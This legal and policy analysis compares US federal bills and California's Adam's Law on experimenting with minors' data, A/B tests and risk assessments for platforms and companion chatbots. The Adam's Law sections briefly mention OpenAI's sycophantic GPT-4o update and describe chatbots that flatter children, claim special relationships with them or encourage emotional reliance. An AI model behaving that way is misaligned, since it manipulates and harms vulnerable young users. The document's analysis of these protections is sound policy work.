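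A platform "knows" a user's age if it has actual knowledge of it or has acted in "willful disregard" of it. A birth date on the account would normally give the platform actual knowledge. Willful disregard would probably cover a manager who hears that an account seems to belong to a ninth-grader and tells staff not to check. Failing to notice a user's age would not be enough.

Other parts of the KIDS Act, including its rules on chatbots, use a stricter standard that also covers what a company should have known. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects this to push platforms to collect more information about users' ages, Roll Call reported. If a platform identified its teenage users to comply with those rules, it would also have actual knowledge under the research ban.

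The bill also lets platforms process personal information solely to measure or report "advertising or content performance, reach, or frequency". A video site could count how many fourteen-year-olds saw an advertisement or watched a clip to the end. Without this exception, ordinary statistics for advertisers and video makers might be illegal. But A/B tests often measure much the same things. On the most natural reading, a platform may count what teenagers watch but may not assign them to groups to see what makes them watch more. A platform that gave every teenager a new feature and compared this month's viewing with last month's could more easily argue that it was only measuring performance.

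The SPY Kids Act gives parents and review boards no role. A parent cannot authorise research that the bill bans, and the bill does not require a company to get anyone's permission for research that falls under an exception. This is a serious gap, because safety research can be riskier for a child than market research. For example, a platform could show upsetting posts to some of its fifteen-year-olds to train a system that detects distress. Under Subpart D, a review board would probably examine that study more closely than a test of two button colours, which the bill would ban.

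### Why a chatbot would probably escape

A service is a covered platform only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it is publicly available to consumers;
- users can create a username that others can search for and follow, or reach in a similar way;
- its primary purpose is sharing and giving access to user-generated content;
- it uses a design feature to promote engagement;
- it uses personal information for advertising, marketing or content recommendations.

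A standalone chatbot would normally fail the second and third. A girl who talks to a companion chatbot is not publishing anything, and other users cannot follow her. A regulator could argue that her messages are user-generated content, but the service is meant to answer them rather than share them.

The KIDS Act also defines chatbots separately and sets specific duties for their providers. Providers must tell minors that the chatbot is an AI system, give crisis line details when a minor raises suicide, and have the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. None of these duties concerns experiments, so the imagined company could still run its A/B test on the fifteen-year-old.

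The ban could apply to a chatbot inside a social network. If Snapchat is a covered platform, which seems likely, Snap could not test a new version of My AI on users it knew were under 17 unless an exception applied. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a companion app where people publish characters and follow each other's profiles. The same test could therefore be illegal in one app and legal in another, even though the chatbot would affect a teenager in much the same way in both.

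The KIDS Act would also require the National Institutes of Health to run a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health, including loneliness, self-harm and social skills. Because HHS would conduct the study, the Common Rule and Subpart D would apply. The timetable looks unworkable because the report is due within four years of the law's enactment, which leaves no time to get approval, recruit families or analyse the results.

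### The Senate's version: ask a parent

The Senate's counterpart is a section of its *Kids Online Safety Act* (KOSA). As introduced in May 2025, KOSA bans market and product research on users a platform knows are under 13, and requires a parent's verifiable consent before such research on users aged 13 to 16. This consent requirement is closer to Subpart D than the House's ban is, although KOSA requires neither the teenager's assent nor a review board.

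The section has no exception for safety. A platform could not ask a group of twelve-year-olds whether its new reporting button was easy to find, even if every parent agreed. But the bill also requires independent audits of platforms, and the auditors must base research on the experiences of minors who use the service, so they could study some questions that the company could not.

KOSA also covers online games, messaging apps and video streaming services. It probably wouldn't cover a standalone chatbot, although a regulator might try to argue that one is a "messaging application", which the bill doesn't define. Only the FTC could enforce the research section, whereas state attorneys general could also enforce the House's ban. An earlier version of KOSA took a milder approach and called for official guidance for platforms that wanted to do this kind of research on minors, according to the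 Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024).

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended KOSA, unanimously according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The committee also approved bills on young people's privacy with AI, on chatbots and on AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. KOSA was awaiting a full Senate vote when the Congressional Research Service published *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) on 24 August, and no vote appears to have been held by early December.

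The two chambers disagree mainly over a duty of care for platforms, which has little to do with research. KOSA would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The House left that duty out, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called its revised text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). If the chambers do not agree before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The 2023 DETOUR Act lapsed in the same way in January 2025.

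### One test under each bill

Suppose a company with 150 million users tests two versions of a chatbot on 20,000 sixteen-year-olds for a month. Half keep the old version, and the other half get one that asks about their feelings and brings up their answers in later conversations. The company knows their ages, and it measures how often they return and how many show signs of distress.

| Bill | If the chatbot has its own app | If it is part of a social network |
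|---|---|---|
| DETOUR Act, 2019 and 2021 | Legal with each teenager's informed consent and the board's approval | The same |
| DETOUR Act, 2023 | Illegal if the company designed the new version to alter emotions; otherwise needs no consent or board | The same |
| SPY Kids Act | Probably not covered | Legal only if the company uses the results solely for safety or another permitted purpose |
| KOSA as introduced | Probably not covered | Legal with a parent's verifiable consent |

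Under the 2023 DETOUR Act, whether a company could test a chatbot change on teenagers would depend on why it made the change. The test would be illegal if the company wanted to comfort lonely teenagers. If it only wanted more background so that the chatbot could give better answers, the bill's rules on experiments would not apply, even though the teenagers would read the same messages.

Under the SPY Kids Act, the company could release the new version because it reduces distress. If distress stays the same but more teenagers come back, the company could not use that increase to justify the release. It could still count return visits as a possible sign of overuse.

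The company could also call the test safety research without making it large enough to find harm. With 10,000 teenagers per version, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in the share who return. But if the new version doubled the share who show heightened emotional attachment from 0.15%, the figure OpenAI reported for its users in general, to 0.3%, the test would miss the increase about four times in ten. A review board could ask for a larger or longer study, but the SPY Kids Act gives nobody that role.

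### Does restricting research reward ignorance?

Critics of such limits worry that companies will find it safer not to know what their products do to children. The SPY Kids Act gives some support to this worry. Its research ban comes close to writing Meyer's A/B illusion into law. A social network could give a new feature to every fourteen-year-old without testing it, but would need a permitted purpose to give it to half of them and compare the groups.

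Companies already have a reason to avoid studying the harms their products may cause, since internal research can become evidence for families who sue. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who opposed the House bill for being too weak, said that social media companies' "own internal documents" had made them aware of harms they were contributing to.

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, the two former Meta researchers, told senators that Meta had acted on that incentive by instructing staff not to investigate some harms to children in virtual reality, so that it could claim not to know about them. Sattizahn gave the example of an interview with a family in Germany, in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in Meta's virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superior ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

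Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety and well-being. This does not address the allegation that lawyers stopped or altered the studies most likely to find harm. Meta also said that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

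That last reply may be right about the law. But if a privacy rule did require the deletion, a rule meant to protect the younger boy also erased the record of what had happened to him. The later versions of the DETOUR Act could have the same effect. If a company discovered a fifteen-year-old in an emotional experiment, her consent would not count under the 2023 text, so the company would have to delete her data from the study, including any sign that the experiment had upset her. Letting the FTC keep a sealed copy would preserve that evidence.

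The two bills would treat an interview like the one in Germany differently if it took place in the United States. Under the SPY Kids Act, Meta could interview both brothers as long as it used what it learned only for safety. KOSA as introduced would let Meta interview the older boy with a parent's consent. It would bar Meta from interviewing the younger boy if he used the service and Meta knew his age.

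The safety exception therefore answers part of the objection. The rest of the ban is also easier to defend than critics allow, because some knowledge about children is dangerous for a company to have. If a platform learns which notification makes fourteen-year-olds pick up their phones at midnight, it will have an incentive to send it. Banning that research may protect them, although a platform could still run the test on adults and send the most effective notification to everyone.

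The objection is much more convincing about what the bills fail to require. Neither the DETOUR Act nor the SPY Kids Act would make a company study a product's safety before releasing it to teenagers. The DETOUR Act would require companies to give public notice of their experiments, but not to publish the findings. The KIDS Act's annual audit must describe how a platform evaluates the effects of design features on minors, but only if the platform has a process for doing so, and the description does not have to be public.

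## California's Adam's Law: risk assessment before release and independent audits

California has passed a law that, unlike either federal bill, requires companies that let children use their companion chatbots to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified version in the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, and this requirement takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law is officially named Adam's Law in honour of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life after talking to ChatGPT about suicide. It also requires independent audits, at first only of the largest companies, and requires companies to test their safety features on children.

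### Four risk levels, a veto and a second attempt

In February 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, which would have sorted children's AI products into four levels of risk. A nine-member state board would have set the criteria by weighing each product's likely harms against its benefits. The table shows the levels as of that April, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064* (2025).

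| Level | Balance of harm and benefit | Examples in the bill | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harm probably outweighs benefit | A companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause a harmful attachment or attempt therapy | The developer must take reasonable steps to keep children out |
| High | Benefit may outweigh harm | Grading pupils; aiming advertisements at children | Assessments before and after release |
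| Moderate | Benefit reasonably outweighs harm | None | No assessment before release |
| Low | Few harms, if any | None | No assessment before release |

Developers at every level would also have had to register their products, label them and submit to independent audits. The committee said the bill was modelled on the EU AI Act, and both treat grading pupils as high-risk. But the EU Act leaves most chatbots out of its high-risk rules, whereas AB 1064 would have barred children from some of them. The version Bauer-Kahan first introduced, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1064* (2025), was stricter and placed companion chatbots in the prohibited level if they were likely to cause any ongoing emotional attachment, harmful or not.

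Legislators later dropped the board and the risk levels, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025) show. The bill that reached Newsom that autumn would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. An industry coalition objected that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this condition. Ordinary advice on losing weight, for example, might encourage an eating disorder in a user who had never mentioned having one. The objection was sound, because testing can reveal dangerous replies but can't prove that a chatbot is incapable of them. Newsom similarly warned in his veto message, reproduced in *Governor's Veto* (2025), that the bill could unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of these tools.

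In October 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a company must tell users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Early versions of SB 243 had required independent audits, but legislators removed the requirement after companies objected.

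Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, with age checks, risk assessments and audits. Other child-safety groups criticised its contents and the idea of OpenAI writing its own regulations, and the two sponsors halted the effort. Adam's Law built on the measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The law passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

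### Which companies the law covers

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which includes only systems that can meet a user's social needs. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do rather than what the company calls it. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. The definition excludes customer service bots, some video game bots and simple voice assistants. Colleges are exempt if they offer a chatbot only for education. Schools have no such exemption, so an AI tutor that remembers a pupil and chats about her day might be covered.

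A company must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Phones and app stores will pass the user's age bracket to apps. In a browser, the company will have to make its own reasonable determination, and under the state's proposed regulations, a user's statement of age would not be enough. This would affect chatbots that people can use without logging in, like the ones that took no action when simulated children stated their age.

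A company that keeps minors out has to check ages and publish how it does so, but it needs no risk assessment or audit. The law is less clear about a company that treats everyone as a child. In the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), the provision for such companies mentions the design rules and data limits but not the risk assessment. Most duties also apply only to a company that allows children "once age has been determined", so a company that never determines ages could argue that it does not have to do a risk assessment. A court would probably reject that reading because it would reward companies for not knowing who their users are.

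### The four harms and the assessment

The assessment must address four "covered harms" that a child's use of the chatbot might cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
- illegal discrimination.

The "reasonable child" standard raises much the same difficulty as the daily-life standard for minimal risk. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could apply the phrase because children differ so much in development and resilience. The standard may also exclude the children who most need protection. Suppose a warmer chatbot is harmless to most fifteen-year-olds but makes a few lonely ones stop seeing their friends. A company could argue that a reasonable child would not have reacted that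 way. Suicide and self-harm would still count, because the first item covers physical harms and does not mention a reasonable child.

For each harm, the company must summarise the results of any evaluation it carried out. It must also describe its methods at a high level, including the public benchmarks and research it consulted, any evaluations of its own, and any child-safety experts who helped design new ones. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why.

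That last requirement is useful because benchmarks can rate the same model very differently, and a company could pick the one that gives its own model the best rating. But the law sets no pass mark and does not require the company to test conversations that last for weeks. It also does not directly state that the company must evaluate every harm. The duty to summarise "any evaluation" could mean that a company with no evaluation of emotional harm has nothing to summarise, though its risk assessment would then hardly be "comprehensive", as the law also requires.

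Earlier versions of the bill required more. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), the April text required an annual assessment that covered children's known vulnerabilities and differences between age groups. By June, the assessment also had to include data from actual use, which would have helped identify harms that take months to appear. One version would also have made companies ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors. The final law instead requires them to take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks they find.

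Under Adam's Law, a company that has taken reasonable measures may release the chatbot however much risk remains, and nobody has to approve the result of its risk assessment. By contrast, a review board can refuse a study on children, and British privacy law at least requires a company to consult the regulator if it rates the remaining risk as high.

The law might still have helped with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and a written assessment of psychological harm would have made that omission harder to overlook. Its staff's hands-on testing was arguably also an evaluation, so the company would have had to summarise the testers' unease in the same document as the good test scores. Managers could still have overruled the testers, but they would have left a record of what they knew.

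### Audits, and who sees the results

A company must have its first child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public if that is later. It must then have another every two years. It also needs an audit before publicly releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives the company a reason to find no increase, much as Snap had a reason to rate the remaining risk of My AI as "medium".

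Until 2032, the audit rules exempt companies with under $500 million in revenue the previous year. A companion app could have millions of lonely users and still bring in less than that. The risk assessment requirement has no revenue threshold, so exempt companies must still write an assessment, even if no outsider ever checks it.

The auditor examines whether the company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law. The auditor must describe the company's measures against each risk and the testing behind them, but does not have to test the chatbot independently, for example by posing as a teenager.

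The law contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Ramos reported that Newsom has signed the bill, so the shorter version should apply if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027. The shorter version omits the ban on hiring an auditor with a financial interest in the company and the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 may supply similar safeguards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law.

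| Document | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company and its auditor |
| Child safety policy | Anyone, on the company's website |
| Full audit report | The company, and the Attorney General on request "for cause", in confidence and with trade secrets removed |
| Summary of the audit's findings | The Attorney General, within 30 business days |
| High-level summary of the audit | Anyone, on the company's website within 90 days |

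A parent will therefore be able to read how a company describes its protections, but not the test results behind them. If a company waits for the deadline, the first public summary of its audit may not appear until spring 2029. Maryland's research law is more open in this respect, because it lets anyone request a review board's minutes.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue, but only for violations of the rules on crisis response, usage safeguards, default settings, notices about AI and harmful replies. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families cannot use Adam's Law to sue a company for skipping its risk assessment, misusing a child's data or avoiding an audit. They keep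 any rights they have under other laws, such as those on defective products.

### A new model, a warmer tone and a memory feature

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue has two million users in California, a tenth of them under 18. In 2030, after its first audit, it plans to replace the model behind its chatbot, test a warmer tone on 1% of users, and add a memory of past conversations. Each change needs a risk assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning an update to the chatbot that "materially changes its functionality or performance".

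| Change | Substantial modification? | Risk assessment before the first user gets it? | Audit first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Almost certainly | Yes | Only if the assessment shows more risk to children |
| Warmer tone for 1% of users | Probably, but open to dispute | Probably | Probably not for the test, but before full release if the assessment shows more risk |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | Only if the assessment shows more risk to children |

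Replacing a chatbot's model normally changes how well the chatbot performs, and it can change how the chatbot treats a child in ways nobody planned. Google made this kind of change when it replaced the model behind Gemini during the school trial in Sierra Leone. A company might avoid an assessment if the new model gave much the same answers at lower cost, but it would have to compare the two models to know that.

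The company would have a better argument about the warmer tone, since it could say that the chatbot has the same functions as before and does equally well on every test. AB 1064, as introduced, would have weakened this argument because it covered any update that materially changed a product's "uses or outputs", and a warmer tone clearly changes outputs. Under the final wording, a prosecutor could answer that a companion chatbot's function is to meet social needs, so its warmth is part of how it performs. This seems the better reading, because Adam's Law itself treats excessive flattery and encouraging a child's emotional reliance as dangers, and it would be odd if a change that made both more likely never needed an assessment.

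If the warmer tone is a substantial modification, the company must complete the risk assessment before the A/B test, even though the test covers only 1% of users. The duty applies before the company makes the chatbot "available to users in the state", with no minimum number, and the test would give the new version to about 20,000 Californians, including 2,000 minors. Unlike the EU's rules on testing in real conditions, Adam's Law does not treat a trial as separate from a release. The rule on audits uses a different phrase, "publicly available", which probably does not describe a version given to a random 1% of users.

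If the company negligently skipped the assessment and all 2,000 minors counted as affected, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. It could avoid the duty by running the test in Nevada, but that would shift the risk from Californian teenagers to others.

Because the assessment must come before the A/B test, the company also cannot use the test's results as evidence in it. It must rely on benchmarks, testers posing as children or data from elsewhere. Lacking those results would matter little for rare harms, since a test on 2,000 minors is too small to reveal them. OpenAI reported heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of its users, and at that rate only about three of the 2,000 minors would show it.

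Memory is the clearest case because it gives the chatbot a new function. The law also requires memory to be off by default for children, and only a parent with a linked account can turn it on. The company therefore cannot turn it on for a random half of its fifteen-year-olds. It could compare versions of the feature among children whose parents have enabled it, or randomly choose which parents to tell about it. For users aged 16 and 17, the law seems to let a company turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening. The company could then run a randomized test on that group without parents' agreement.

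A parent's choice to enable memory is the closest the law comes to parental permission for a test. But the parent agrees only to the feature and isn't told that the company will compare two versions of it. No one has to ask for the child's agreement either.

### Whether companies may experiment with children's data

The data rules may restrict product tests more than the risk assessment does. A company may use the personal information it gathers from a child through the chatbot only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a product or service the child requested, to protect safety, security or the integrity of the service, or to comply with the law and defend legal claims. The permitted uses do not include improving the product or learning what keeps children talking.

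California's privacy law defines personal information broadly, and a record of when an identifiable user returned to the chatbot would normally count. In the imagined test on the fifteen-year-old, the company used such records to find out whether ending replies with a question brought people back. It did not need to know this to give her the chatbot she had asked for. If she lived in California, the test would probably break the law, even if adding a question to the end of a reply were too small a change to need a risk assessment.

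The company could respond that regular testing is part of maintaining the service, and that it looks only at totals, which privacy law generally treats more leniently. The first claim would be plausible for a test of whether a new server slows replies, but much less so for a test of how often users return. The second is also a weak defence, because the company has to use individual children's records to produce the totals. It could more safely measure only the adults in the test, but would then learn nothing about how the change affected minors.

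Adam's Law gives companies more freedom to run safety tests, such as comparing two break reminders. As under the SPY Kids Act, a company could not then use the same records to get teenagers to return more often. But Adam's Law also covers standalone chatbots, which the federal bill probably would not cover.

The limits apply even if a parent consents to the study, but open trials may be able to avoid them. If a seventeen-year-old signs up to try an experimental version, that version is arguably a service she requested, and the company may use her data to provide it. A company that invites volunteers is therefore in a better legal position than one that assigns users to a test without asking, although the law does not mention consent to experiments.

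A company may share children's personal information with a university if this is necessary for safety, but it is not required to. An earlier version of the bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised data from the audits, but the final law does not. Prosecutors would struggle to find violations, because companies do not have to announce their experiments or list them in their public safety policies.

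### A duty to test on children

Adam's Law contains an unusual duty to involve children in testing. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, a company that admits children must test its interface "with representative samples of child users and parents" to make sure people can find and use the safety features. The company must also document the related design decisions.

This requirement is sensible because a time limit or a link to a crisis line is of little use to a child who can't find it. An adult who had read the instructions might never have noticed the trouble the boy in the Washington study had shutting down his toy.

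The law sets no rules for how the tests are run. It does not require a parent's permission, a child's assent or a review board's approval, and it does not give children a right to stop. Federal research rules would rarely apply, because companies usually pay for such tests themselves and would call them product design. California's statute on consent to experiments covers only medical ones. A careful company would probably ask parents anyway, but a company that gave different menus to random teenagers without telling them or their parents could also claim to have complied.

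The word "representative" even favours the second approach, a random choice among existing accounts, because families who answer an invitation and sign a form may be better informed than average and more interested in parental controls. But a random choice gives nobody a chance to refuse. The law does not resolve this conflict or set a sample size. If one child in twenty cannot find the crisis link, a test with 20 children has about a 36% chance of including no such child.

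Most of these tests would be harmless, and a review board would probably decide that asking a child to find the time limits poses minimal risk. Crisis features need more care, because a child may have to type something about suicide before the link appears. A company could instead show children a picture of the screen or have an adult trigger the link beforehand. It should not rely on distressed children coming across the feature by chance during a live test. One more sentence in the law could have required permission and assent, with outside review for anything that might upset a child.

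The duty to include real children is also narrow, since it applies only to tests of the interface. A company could show that every child found the break reminder without studying whether it led anyone to take a break. The auditor has to document how the company tested its protective measures, but those tests can use simulated children.

### The arguments over the law, and the courts

The bill's supporters thought companies had already been testing these products on children by releasing them. Adam Raine's parents said companies had "unleashed" powerful chatbots on children with vastly inadequate protections. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to companies that profit from minors by treating them as mere "data points". Common Sense Media also supported the bill, as did OpenAI, which the Raines are suing. OpenAI said the law "pairs strong protections with continued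 access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Some child advocates wanted stricter rules, and a teachers' union asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. The final law instead requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship with the child, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. Companies can still build friendly chatbots and test how friendly to make them.

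The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued in June that annual assessments of each product were unworkable and that publishing internal analyses would discourage candour. The concern about candour deserves weight, because an engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read the assessment may leave out the worst finding. Legislators largely met these objections by removing punitive damages, tying the assessment to new releases and modifications, and leaving it unpublished, which means the public must trust a document it cannot read.

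TechNet, another trade group, argued that audits are costly and do not necessarily make products safer than strong internal testing does. But internal testing failed at OpenAI in 2025, and nobody at Snap noticed a mistaken rating in four successive assessments, which an outside auditor might well have caught. TechNet also argued that fixed limits, such as one hour per session and two hours a day, replace the judgement that a risk assessment is supposed to provide, and are poorly suited to a seventeen-year-old doing schoolwork. That is a fair criticism, but parents can change the limits.

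No lawsuit against Adam's Law appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The most likely challenge would be under the First Amendment. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned that a ban on "excessive sycophancy" could violate it, and legislators replaced that term with "excessive praise or flattery". The Assembly committee's staff argued that the government may restrict what an AI system produces when no person chose the message. They cited a Florida case in which a judge allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's death to proceed despite Character.AI's free-speech defence. That case has since settled, and no authoritative ruling has decided the question.

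The risk assessment may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than the rules on flattery. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the part of an earlier California law that made online businesses assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content. The court thought this requirement probably compelled companies to express opinions. California could reply that Adam's Law concerns what happens to children rather than what they see, and that it does not make companies give the assessment to the state. But a chatbot mostly harms children through its replies, so a company could argue that it cannot assess the harm without assessing the content.
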